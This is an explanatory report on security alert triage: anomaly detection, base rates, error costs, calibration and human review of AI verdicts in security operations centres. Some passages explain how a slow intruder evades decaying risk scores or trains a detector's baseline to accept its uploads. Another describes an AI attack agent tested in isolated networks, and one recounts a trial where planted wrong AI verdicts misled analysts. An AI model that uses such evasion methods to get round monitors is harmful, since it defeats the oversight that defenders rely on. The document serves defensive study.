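Risk in Canale's system halves every six hours, so three signals of 0.4 that arrive six hours apart reach only 0.56 and raise no alert. This makes an intruder who acts slowly harder to detect. But when Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day, because unrelated anomalies had more time to add up.

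The software can also pass part of a signal's weight to linked users and devices, for instance from the clerk's laptop to the server it contacted. With false alarms limited to ten a day, this raised recall from 62% to 81% for attacks that left traces in several parts of the network, but had almost no effect for other attacks. It also requires accurate records of who uses what. Without the device inventory, the software treated a clerk and her laptop as two separate entities, each with half the evidence, and false alarms rose by 64%.

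### Clusters, sequences and signatures

The z-score is calculated for one measurement at a time, so it can miss an unusual combination. A clerk may upload large files at month-end and work at night during the stocktake, but never upload large files at night. Clustering methods treat each hour of activity as a point with one coordinate per measurement and group the points that lie close together. A new point's anomaly score is its distance from the nearest group. An Isolation Forest also scores points, but without grouping them. It repeatedly divides the points with random cuts and gives a high score to any point that can be separated from the others in a few cuts. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) examines a related method, Random Cut Forest, which the log-search tool OpenSearch uses for data that arrive continuously.

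Sequence models estimate the probability of each event given the events before it. Suppose the clerk's account logs in, opens a folder, compresses it and uploads the result, and the model gives these steps probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.01 and 0.05. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.61, 4.61 and 3.00, which average 2.48. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 12, so the sequence was as hard to predict as a series of choices among 12 equally likely options. A sequence whose steps each had a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. Language models trained on logs can produce the same score.

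Signatures describe known attacks instead of normal activity, so they miss new attacks but need no learning period. Canale ran signatures, an Isolation Forest, a sequence model and several other methods on the same simulated data.

| Method | What it flags | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Events that match a known bad pattern | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
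| Baselines per user and device | New pairings and unusual volumes | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Isolation Forest | Hours of activity that are easy to separate | 36% | 270 | 3% |
| Sequence model | Events that rarely follow the previous two | 58% | 14,000 | 4% |
| Combined signals, weighted by rarity | Users and devices with several rare signals | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Combined signals with links and learned exceptions | The same, spread across connected users and devices | 71% | 19 | 71% |

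Each of the first four methods in the table found less than a tenth of the attacks within the limit that Canale considered workable for analysts. SIEM rules found 52% once the software had learned which rules fired on harmless activity and suppressed their alerts. The sequence model found 81% of attacks that involved people's accounts, while signatures found 90% of attacks inside running programs, where a single forbidden operation can reveal the attack. A company that replaced its signatures with anomaly detection would lose that coverage. All these percentages are best cases, because the simulated network recorded everything and had complete identity records.

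### Darktrace's "pattern of life"

Darktrace, a British security company, built its business on anomaly detection. In an undated white paper promoting its product, the company says that the software learns a "pattern of life" for every user and device, and for the relationships between them. It describes the learning as unsupervised, meaning that nobody labels activity as harmless or malicious in advance. It says the software also revises its probabilities as new activity arrives, compares users with their peers and the wider organisation, and connects weak indicators from email, cloud services and the network.

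In one of the white paper's examples, someone logged in to an employee's account at a food supplier and downloaded expense reports and invoices from Box, a file-storage service. The hour and location were unusual for that employee, though the employee might have opened the same documents on another day. In another example, someone logged in to an account at an American insurer from an internet address that none of the company's other accounts had used. Four days later, there was a login from the United Arab Emirates, and then a new rule was created for handling the account's email. The white paper contains no formulas, error rates or failures, so these cases are evidence that the method can work but don't show how often it does.

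Flagging an anomaly does not always stop an attack. *Darktrace's Detection of Unattributed Ransomware* (Sánchez Rocafort, 2023) describes a customer that asked Darktrace for help in March 2023, a few hours after criminals had encrypted its files. Darktrace's software had recorded unusual scanning by some of the affected devices in late January. Before the encryption, a server made two transfers, one of about 8 GB and one of over 4 GB, to a legitimate file-sharing service, which a list of known malicious addresses might not have included. The customer had not allowed the software to block connections by itself. Sánchez Rocafort, a Darktrace analyst, doesn't report how many other devices behaved just as oddly in January and turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to say whether anyone should have acted sooner.

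Darktrace has more recently defended its method by arguing that AI attackers vary their behaviour. For *Offensive Agents* (2026), its researchers ran an OpenAI model trained for attack exercises 42 times in isolated test networks. The same instructions led to different attack paths, so a signature for one fixed sequence would be of limited use. But the sample instructions included a warning that the slowest agent would be deactivated, and an attacker in a hurry tends to be easier to detect. Espionage groups, by contrast, use a network's own functions to evade detection, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response business.

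### Sommer and Paxson's objection

In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, who worked on network monitoring at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, asked why so few organisations used the anomaly detectors that researchers kept publishing. Their paper, *Outside the Closed World*, argues that unusual activity is a poor indicator of malicious activity.

1. Machine learning is best at recognising more of what it has already seen. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector has only ordinary activity to learn from and has to treat everything else as suspect, which is safe only if its examples cover all ordinary activity.
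2. They never do, because network traffic varies enormously even when nothing is wrong.
3. A high score therefore means that the activity is new to the detector. Someone still has to find out what happened and whether the organisation permits it. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap.
4. Mistakes in both directions are expensive. Every false alarm takes an analyst's time, and one missed attack can do serious damage.
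5. Researchers struggle to measure how well a detector works, because realistic data are scarce and attackers adapt.

They concluded that a general search for anomalies was unlikely to succeed in practice. They did not reject machine learning, but advised researchers to choose a narrow target, understand the threat and explain what a detector's results mean.

Defenders of anomaly detection usually say there is no good alternative. Xu et al. argue that a classifier trained on known attacks becomes brittle when attackers change their methods, and that a detector only needs to put a few suspicious machines at the top of an analyst's list. Those who make this argument accept that unusual activity is not necessarily malicious, but are betting that attacks will still rank near the top.

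Recent tests give mixed support to the assumption that malicious activity looks unusual. They often report the AUC, the probability that a random malicious item gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) trained a language model on harmless logs and used perplexity as the score. On one part of the test data the AUC fell below 50%, which means harmless entries tended to look more unusual than the attack. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five published detectors on data from company machines. These detectors draw a graph of which programs opened which files and connections, then look for unusual parts of it. Against a real attack that hijacked cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency, four of the five had an AUC below 65%. The fifth, Nodlink, reached 92%, apparently because the attacker's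 encoded commands looked unlike anything else on the machine.

Xiao and colleagues also found direct support for the claim about variety. In a standard research dataset, behaviour absent from the training data made up less than a fifth of the log entries for over 96% of programs. On a real company machine, this was true of only about 65% of programs, and for about 20%, all the behaviour was new to the detector. In Canale's simulation, his combined system's detection rate for attacks with new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5% as the number of harmless new programs rose to 300 a day.

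The best answer to Sommer and Paxson is to combine several rare signals rather than judge activity on one anomaly. This made a large difference in Canale's tests, and his hour-by-hour baselines for particular database tables have the sort of narrow target Sommer and Paxson recommended. But the best combined system's recall fell from 97% to 30% on attack types he added after tuning the rules, which weakens the common sales claim that anomaly detection catches unknown attacks. On a real login log from Los Alamos National Laboratory, his systems found a simulated intruder only once without exceeding the false-alarm limit.

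The semantic gap also remains. As *IDSForge* (2026) points out, a detector that compares a single number with a threshold gives analysts little to go on. Language models may help. Xiao and colleagues had one decode a command from the mining attack and identify the script it downloaded, which comes closer to establishing malice than any measure of rarity. This example doesn't show whether such models can be trusted to investigate whole cases.

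### When the business changes

Suppose the spare-parts company opens a warehouse in Poland, moves its files to a new cloud service and starts a night shift. These changes produce activity that is missing from the baselines. Researchers call this concept drift. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that even subtle changes in harmless traffic can sharply increase false positives. Xiao and colleagues trained their five detectors on one day of activity from a machine whose use kept changing, then ran them on the following week. Three flagged more than 23% of the harmless items. One user set off alarms by downloading a lot of images during an online meeting. In two detectors, about half the false alarms came from activity that appeared in the training data, but rarely.

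Xiao and colleagues reduced Nodlink's false-positive rate from about 25% to 10% by grouping similar programs and treating the frequent ones as harmless. Analysts could then check one program per group, which cut their work by two-thirds. However, this method may treat an attack as harmless if it is also frequent. In the mining case, the attacker's files ran so many times that Nodlink flagged each malicious item an average of 244 times.

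The more general remedy is to keep retraining the model. A drift detector compares recent activity with an older sample and signals a need for retraining when the two differ, but that difference doesn't show that a new model will be better. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, using classifiers trained with labelled attacks. Replacement models could do worse than the old ones when trained on only a quarter as much data, but on average they did no worse when the amounts were equal. In 13 replays of real traffic in its original order, always updating the model never did worse than never updating it. So a company should probably retrain, but on enough data, and compare the old and new models before switching.

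### When the intruder was there first

Continuous learning can also teach the software to treat an intruder's activity as normal. Suppose the laptop's baseline moves a tenth of the way towards each night's total, and an intruder uploads 400 MB every night. After 14 nights the baseline has risen from 40 MB to 318 MB, so the nightly upload is only about a quarter above it. The company could exclude flagged activity from the learning, but then the new night shift would keep triggering alarms until someone told the software to accept its activity.

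An intruder who is already in the network when the software is installed may never stand out as abnormal. Mandiant found that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Microsoft says some of Sentinel's anomaly models typically train for 7 to 21 days, so a 14-day intrusion could span an entire training period if the period is short.

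Xiao and colleagues tested a real case of this kind, in which a thief had been on a machine since before any detector was installed. They trained five detectors on four days of that machine's logs, and four did about as well as chance. The fifth, Nodlink, still reached an AUC of 94%, because the thief's activity was a small minority of its training data and so still looked rare. It flagged 11 of the 12 malicious processes, but also about 1,500 harmless ones. Nodlink's AUC fell to 55% when the researchers trained it instead on a machine known to be clean, because that machine was a test system and almost everything on the real one looked strange by comparison. A company that suspects an intrusion would do better to search for it by other means before relying on a new baseline.

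### Profiles of staff

The records used to detect a stolen password also contain information about its owner. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* compares employees by the applications they use, their logins, their internet addresses and their browsers. From a few months of this data, a manager could infer when someone starts work, where they spend their weekends and perhaps that they have begun to sleep badly. Darktrace's white paper lists "inappropriately behaving employees" among the threats its product finds, so monitoring staff is part of what the company sells.

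Peer comparison also burdens some employees more than others. A clerk who works at night because she cares for a parent will look unusual beside her colleagues every week, even if her own habits are regular. Security teams can limit the intrusion by hiding names until an alert justifies an investigation and keeping the profiles away from managers who assess performance. Employees' legal rights over these profiles vary by country. Denning raised the concern in 1987, asking whether users would feel better protected or feel that Big Brother was watching.

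## Thresholds, rare events and the two kinds of error

Suppose the spare-parts company buys a network detector that flags 99% of hostile events and only 0.1% of harmless ones. If about one event in 100,000 is hostile, about 99 out of 100 alerts will be false, because harmless events vastly outnumber hostile ones. The company could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more attacks. The right threshold depends on how rare serious cases are and how much harm each kind of error does.

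### Why most alerts are false

The explanation is a result in probability called Bayes' rule, which Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied to security alarms. Let I mean that an event is hostile and A that the detector raises an alert, and read the vertical bar as "given". There are two ways to write the probability that both are true:

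P(A) × P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I)

Dividing both sides by P(A) gives the probability that an alert is true. Alerts come from either hostile or harmless events, so P(A) is the sum of those two cases, and

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Here P(I) is the base rate, P(A | I) is recall, and P(A | not I) is the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless events that the detector flags. The result, P(I | A), is precision. With the company's figures it is

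0.00001 × 0.99 / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) = 0.0098,

or about 1%. The table gives the same calculation as daily counts, next to a mail classifier that flags 95% of urgent messages and 2% of routine ones.

| | Network detector | Mail classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Truly serious | 10 | 100 |
| True flags | about 10 | 95 |
| False flags | about 1,000 | 198 |
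| Precision | 1% | 32% |
| Serious cases missed | one every ten days | 5 a day |

The mail classifier is much worse than the detector at telling cases apart. An urgent message is about 48 times as likely to be flagged as a routine one, while a hostile event is 990 times as likely to set off the detector as a harmless one. But the classifier's flags are more likely to be correct, because urgent messages make up 1% of the mail and hostile events make up only 0.001% of network activity.

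Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. With one false alarm per 100,000 records, about two-thirds of alarms would be true if the detector caught every hostile record, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. With one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% of alarms would be true, and he expected staff to stop caring about alarms at that point. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness far more than recall does. The same holds for the spare-parts company. If recall fell from 99% to 50%, precision would halve to 0.5%, but a false-positive rate ten times lower would raise precision to 9%.

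A second check on the detector's alerts can raise precision considerably. About 1% of the roughly 1,010 alerts are true, the same base rate as in the company's mail. If a second program keeps 95% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones, about 9 true and 20 false alerts remain, and precision rises to 32%. This works only if the second program uses new evidence, such as a calendar of approved scans. If it scores the same features again, it will tend to repeat the detector's mistakes. *Carbon Filter* (2024) reports that a filter tested on tens of millions of customers' alerts improved the signal-to-noise ratio six-fold, which would raise precision here to about 6%.

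Each extra check also filters out some real attacks. An illustrative model in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) assumes that analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they review. When they can review all alerts instead of 12%, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%.

### 115 million alerts at one research centre

Axelsson had to guess his base rate, but Yang and colleagues measured one at a supercomputing centre with a security team of nine. The centre's network monitoring raised 115.6 million alerts between 2018 and 2022. The daily average was about 134,000 until August 2020 and 24,000 to 25,000 from December 2020. The shares given earlier (0.01% successful attacks, 27% failed attempts and 49% benign triggers) cover only the later period, which had 14.4 million alerts. The researchers could not explain the other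 24%.

Even the 0.01% comes almost entirely from one incident. In November 2021 an attacker got into a database server through an account with no password and used the server to scan other networks, setting off 1,101 alerts. The other two successful attacks in that period set off 13 alerts between them. Without the database attack, the share of alerts linked to successful attacks would have been about one in a million.

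The first alert about the database server came two minutes after the break-in. An analyst blocked the server nearly three and a half hours later, on a day with almost 18,000 alerts. If the attacker had not started scanning, there might have been no alert.

The network alerts missed 4 of 11 successful attacks, and a lower threshold would not have exposed them. All four involved compromised user accounts, and the intruders did things that cause little unusual traffic, such as stealing credentials or sending a few phishing emails. Users noticed two of the attacks, and other tools or people outside the team found the other two. To catch such attacks, a company needs another source of evidence, such as monitoring on the machines themselves.

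### The dispute over "99% false positives"

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. The figure in their title comes from a remark by one lead analyst, "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", rather than from a measurement. In their separate survey of 20 practitioners, one reported one real threat per 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in 200.

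The Oxford team wanted to resolve a contradiction between an earlier study and its own survey. Kokulu and colleagues had interviewed 18 SOC staff and found that they did not consider false positives a significant problem, yet 14 of the 20 people in the Oxford survey agreed that their tools produced them frequently. The interviews suggested that people meant different things by the term. Some analysts called an alert a "false alarm" only if there was no security event behind it, and did not blame the tool for benign triggers. Alahmadi and her co-authors concluded that most of the lead analyst's 99% were benign triggers.

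The distinction can be hard to draw. One SOC had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Those words are also a database command that attackers insert into web forms, so every sale set off an alarm. The rule matched the words its author had chosen, but there was no security event.

The false-positive rate depends heavily on the definition. A vendor who counts only alerts that fired in error could claim that at most 24% of the alerts in Yang's data were false positives, since that is the unexplained share, while an analyst who counts every alert not linked to a successful attack would say 99.99%. According to *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024), Microsoft's dataset grades security incidents as true positive, benign positive or false positive based on customers' responses, which avoids some of the confusion.

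A benign trigger takes up an analyst's time just as a false alarm does, so SOCs often add an exception to the rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that an exception changes the rule permanently, whereas triage affects only the alerts. If the furniture seller's SOC excluded the words "drop table", it would stop seeing real attacks that use them.

The Oxford interviews and Yang's data date from 2022 or earlier, before SOCs began to use AI agents. Newer surveys mostly count alerts without establishing how many were real, and their counts vary widely. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a Ponemon Institute survey in which organisations averaged 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a median of roughly 100 a day and a mean close to 1,000, because a few very large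 organisations pull up the average. Security vendors commissioned or published both surveys. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) counted alerts directly and recorded 15,060 in a week from a single tool on 44 servers at one software company, of which 1,866 came from an attack they had staged.

Researchers still rely on Yang's figure of 0.01% for the share of alerts that are real, as *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) does. Figures from the security vendor Intezer imply a much higher share. Its undated *Alert fatigue is costing you* reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts labelled low-severity or informational, and equates this to about 50 threats a year at an organisation with 450,000 alerts. That implies about 5,000 confirmed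 incidents a year, or just over 1% of all alerts. Intezer probably counts many threats that never did any damage.

### What each error costs

An alert that is probably false may still deserve attention. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that a company that responds to every alarm pays to investigate many false ones, but a company that ignores alarms gets no benefit from its detector. A company can decide whether to respond by comparing the cost of investigating a false alarm with the cost of missing a real intrusion.

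Let p be the probability that a case is serious. Escalating a harmless case wastes an amount C_false, and closing a serious one loses C_miss. The average cost of escalating is therefore (1 − p) × C_false, and the average cost of closing is p × C_miss. Escalating is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose having someone read a message costs £5 and missing an urgent one costs £2,000. The threshold is 5 / 2,005, so a message is worth reviewing if it has even a 0.25% chance of being urgent. The same rule applies to defensive action. If shutting down part of the network costs £50,000 and a breach costs £500,000, the threshold is 50,000 / 550,000, or about 9%. An alert with a 1% chance of being true is well worth an analyst's time but does not justify a shutdown.

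Under the rule, staff without a classifier should read all 10,000 of the company's messages, because the base rate of 1% is already above 0.25%. This would cost £50,000 a day and avoid £200,000 of losses. The classifier passes 9,707 messages as routine, and these are safe enough to leave unread because only 5 of them, or about 0.05%, are urgent. Reading all 9,707 would cost about £48,500 and prevent £10,000 of losses.

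The formula assumes that escalating a serious case costs nothing and always prevents the loss. Including the £5 cost of reviewing an urgent message barely changes the threshold, but if reviewers recognise only 80% of the urgent messages they read, it rises to about 0.31%. The assumptions matter more for the shutdown. Because the company pays the £50,000 whether or not the attack is real, the threshold rises to 10%. If the shutdown also comes too late to prevent half the damage, the threshold is 20%.

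C_false is also hard to estimate. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate incidents, gives extra weight to missed attacks on the grounds that a false alarm wastes time but does no direct security harm. That is reasonable when an alarm leads to a review, but not when it leads to a shutdown. Large numbers of false alarms can also lead staff to dismiss a true one. In 2013 a detection tool at the American retailer Target spotted malware installed to steal customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it, possibly because staff distrusted the tool.

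Because the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm, the system with the best overall score may not be the best one to buy. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models sort 300 patient messages by the care needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest score on a combined measure of precision and recall, but it rated 8 of the 63 urgent or emergency messages as less than urgent. GPT-4o-mini had a lower combined score but underrated only one of the 63. A clinic worried about missing emergencies might well prefer GPT-4o-mini.

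### Calibration

The cost rule requires a real probability, and a confidence score may not be one. A system is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are serious. Suppose the mail classifier gives 4,000 messages a score of 0.1% and the company closes them, but 0.5% of them are urgent. Missing those 20 urgent messages costs £40,000, while reading all 4,000 would have cost £20,000.

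Scores can also be far too high, because developers often train systems on data in which serious cases are common. The complaint about pump seals had a score of 0.83, which corresponds to odds of about 4.9 to 1 that it is urgent. If the classifier learned from equal numbers of urgent and routine messages, but routine messages outnumber urgent ones by 99 to 1 in the company's mail, the correct odds are 4.9 to 99, a probability of about 4.7% rather than 83%. That is still enough to justify a £5 review. Security test data can be even less realistic. In the eight sets of alerts that Uetz and colleagues used, the share that came from attacks ranged from 1% to 98%. They left out another set because it had only two attack alerts in 130,000, which is probably closer to what a SOC sees.

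To calibrate a system, developers compare its scores with the outcomes of cases that people have labelled, then fit a curve that converts each score into a probability. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) tried this on a public network traffic dataset, assuming that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm. The cost rule gives a threshold of 9% under that assumption. With uncalibrated scores and a threshold of 70%, one of their models missed 32,490 attacks and raised 9,285 false alarms. With calibrated scores and the 9% threshold, it missed 2,286 attacks and raised 20,396 false alarms. The researchers changed the threshold and the calibration together, so much of the gain may come from the lower threshold. They only simulated the analysts' decisions, and attacks are far more common in their data than on a real network.

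Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. Gupta's corrected confidence score, for example, was the same for every ticket.

### Confident errors

Many companies let software handle the cases where its confidence score is high and send the rest to people. This catches mistakes only if the software tends to give its wrong answers low scores. A model may misread a message the same way every time, with high confidence.

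Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave three small language models questions about company accounts that required a calculation, then had each model answer every question eight more times. Depending on the model, 5% to 19% of all its answers were wrong even though all eight repeats agreed with them.

Wang then supposed that staff had time to check 20% of the answers and would start with those that looked least certain. Wang measured certainty from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words and by asking the model whether its answer was right. Staff would have found 7% to 25% of the confident errors, compared with 20% if they had checked answers at random. A program trained to recognise errors from the model's internal calculations did better, finding 26% to 40%. But it works only for companies that run the model themselves and needs retraining for each new task. Wang did not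 test larger models, which may make fewer such errors.

Asking a second model does not fully solve the problem either. In the test by Zhou and Li, two models that agreed a message needed a clinician's review within 24 to 48 hours could still be right only about a quarter of the time. This is partly the base-rate effect, since only 12% of the messages belonged in that category. Agreement that a patient could manage at home was much more reliable, so a clinic might accept agreement for some categories and not for others. The two researchers who set the correct labels were not clinicians.

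### When staff cannot review everything

Under the cost rule, people may receive more cases than they have time to read. If an investigation costs £20 and a breach costs £500,000, any alert with more than a 0.004% chance of being true is worth investigating, but few SOCs could investigate that many. The practical alternative is to rank the cases and work down the list until time runs out. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) applies this approach to Microsoft's incident data. Experts picked the 20 incidents that deserved attention first in each of 499 organisations' queues, which gives developers a ranking to test their software against.

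Uetz and colleagues ranked alerts by five signals: the severity of the rule that fired, how many alerts the machine had, how many different rules they came from, how rare they were, and whether they came at irregular times. Together, the signals gave an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. Even at 0.92, an average of 8% of harmless alerts rank above a given attack alert. That is 80 out of 1,000 harmless alerts, but it would be over 10,000 with the 130,000 alerts in the set the researchers left out. The method also used alerts that came after the one it was scoring. When it could use only earlier alerts, its average AUC fell to 0.75, so a SOC that wants good rankings may have to wait for more evidence while an attack continues.

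More sophisticated software doesn't always rank alerts better. *CT0* (2026) describes an AI model for cybersecurity and tests it on 1.59 million alerts from simulated networks. The alerts were sorted into groups, and there was time to review only a quarter of the groups. Ranking the groups by their number of alerts kept 42.4% of the groups linked to attacks. The AI model kept 6.0%, far fewer than a random choice would have. It had little to work from except the name of the rule and a rough count. Counting probably did well because the simulated attacks set off many alerts. It would have failed at Yang's supercomputing centre on an attack that set off just one.

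A case that is likely to be serious may also be one that a reviewer can do little about. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking by

review value = risk × chance that a review can fix the problem × impact / cost of the review.

The test used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong, and allowed time to review 20%. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both found about 40% of the wrong answers, the most that the limit allowed. But simple rules based on the published evidence could correct only about 43 of the errors that the risk ranking found, compared with about 102 of those that the review value ranking found.

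However, the errors left unread under the review-value ranking were more serious on average, because the worst errors were often the hardest to correct. In one test run, every answer that overstated the scope of the evidence went unread. A company should therefore judge carefully what a review can achieve. A reviewer may be unable to answer a question about a faulty relief valve, for example, but can still phone the customer and tell them not to restart the boiler.

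### The sender's language and writing style

High overall recall can hide poor results for some senders. Suppose 80 of the company's 100 urgent messages are in English and 20 are in other languages, and the classifier flags 78 of the English ones and 17 of the others. Recall is still 95% overall, but the classifier misses 15% of urgent messages in other languages and only 2.5% of those in English.

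Writing style can affect errors, as it did when TickIt processed bland or exaggerated messages. There is less evidence about the effect of language. Zhou and Li warn that their results may not hold for messages in languages other than English. They also excluded messages of fewer than 20 or more than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), so their figures don't cover a two-line plea in broken English or a very long complaint.

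A company can measure the difference itself by having people label a sample of messages in each language, including messages that the software passed as routine. The sample needs to be fairly large. If true recall is 85%, an estimate from 20 urgent messages has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, compared with about 5 for an estimate from 200. If recall is low for a language, the company could lower the threshold for that language and accept more false flags, or send messages in that language straight to someone who reads it.

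## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Companies often respond to concerns about these errors by saying that a person checks the software's decisions. A human check makes a decision safer only if the reviewer has enough time, can see the relevant evidence, judges independently of the software and has the power to change the outcome. The spare-parts company can use simple arithmetic to work out whether its reviewers have enough time.

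### Ten minutes for each alert

The company's network detector raises about 1,000 alerts a day. In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment at a commercial SOC in the Netherlands and allowed ten minutes for each alert, after consulting the SOC's senior analysts. At that rate, an analyst who spends seven hours of a shift on alerts can assess 42. The company would need 24 analysts on duty every day, and about 34 on the payroll to cover weekends.

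If four analysts are on duty, they can assess 168 of the day's 1,000 alerts properly and leave 832 unopened, or open all 1,000 and spend 1.7 minutes on each. About ten of the day's alerts are real, so a random 168 would include fewer than two of them on average. The service desk has a similar problem, because spending one minute on each of 10,000 messages takes 167 hours.

A court in Los Angeles shows what hurried checking can miss. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check the papers against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that staff have about four minutes per case, while the researchers' law students took 14 minutes on average. Of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, the researchers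 found that it should have refused 4% and reduced the amount in another 10%. Lack of time may not explain every error. The court's records would still show that a person had reviewed every case, including those with errors.

Reviewers may also stop paying attention after handling a long stream of alerts that are nearly all harmless, a problem known as alert fatigue. If 1% of alerts are real and each alert takes ten minutes to review, an analyst works an average of 1,000 minutes, more than two shifts, to find one attack. Most of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from interviews, so it is hard to say how many attacks analysts miss because of it.

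### Automation bias

Software that gives a verdict on each case saves time, but it can also influence the reviewer. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's verdict when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. For example, a clerk might pay an invoice because the software wrongly approved it, or an analyst might overlook an intruder because no alert appeared.

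One way to measure the bias is to record people's judgement before and after they see the software's output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes counting the cases in which a wrong output leads someone to abandon a correct first answer. It also reports that some studies found people relied on automation more under time pressure, while others found they relied on it less.

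Reviewers also seem to correct fewer errors when disagreeing takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. A service desk that lets staff accept a draft reply with one click but requires a form to reject it is therefore likely to get fewer rejections, whatever the quality of the drafts.

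Practitioners worry about relying too much on language models. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations about these models for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). Asked to rate five risks, the staff gave over-reliance the highest rating in almost every interview. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One manager said that people find the tool works, skip one review because it is easier, and then skip more, until the model is making decisions that nobody formally assigned to it. Others blamed tiredness, inexperience, fluent explanations and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a machine is involved in the decision. The interviewers had put over-reliance on the list, which may have made it more prominent, and interviews cannot show how often it leads to a missed attack.

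### Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent

An experiment by Microsoft comes closer to measuring that. Employees at many companies can report suspicious emails, and analysts then decide which are malicious. Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts these reports. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a test of the agent with 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft, each of whom judged 25 emails.

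Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation, with the emails it had flagged as malicious first. The last 59 saw the emails in the same order as the second group but did not know that an agent had arranged them. All the analysts could inspect screenshots, links and attachments, and the fastest and most accurate earned up to $85. A correct verdict on a malicious email earned four times as many points as one on a harmless email.

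The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors by giving some malicious emails a "not malicious" verdict with a plausible explanation, and some harmless ones a "malicious" verdict. Each analyst's queue contained one error of each kind, along with four malicious and 19 harmless emails that the agent had judged correctly. The second group also learned that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.

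| Agent's verdict | What the figure measures | Analysts shown the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | Called the email malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Wrong "malicious" | Called the harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Correct "not malicious" | Called the email harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Wrong "not malicious" | Missed the malicious email | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Analysts who saw a "malicious" verdict apparently still made up their own minds, and they spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group. "Not malicious" verdicts had a large effect. About 17% of analysts would have missed the planted email without help, so the wrong verdict seems to account for the other 29 percentage points.

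Some of that difference may come from the order of the emails. The misleading verdict always appeared after the flagged emails, when analysts may have been tired or expecting harmless mail. The control group could see the same email anywhere in the queue. The third group's results could have separated the effect of the order from the effect of the verdict, but Bono doesn't report how often that group missed these emails.

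Trusting the agent also reduced false alarms. The control group wrongly called about a third of the ordinary harmless emails malicious, while analysts who saw the agent's verdicts made this mistake much less often. Relying on the "not malicious" verdicts was reasonable on average, since 19 of the 20 in each queue were right.

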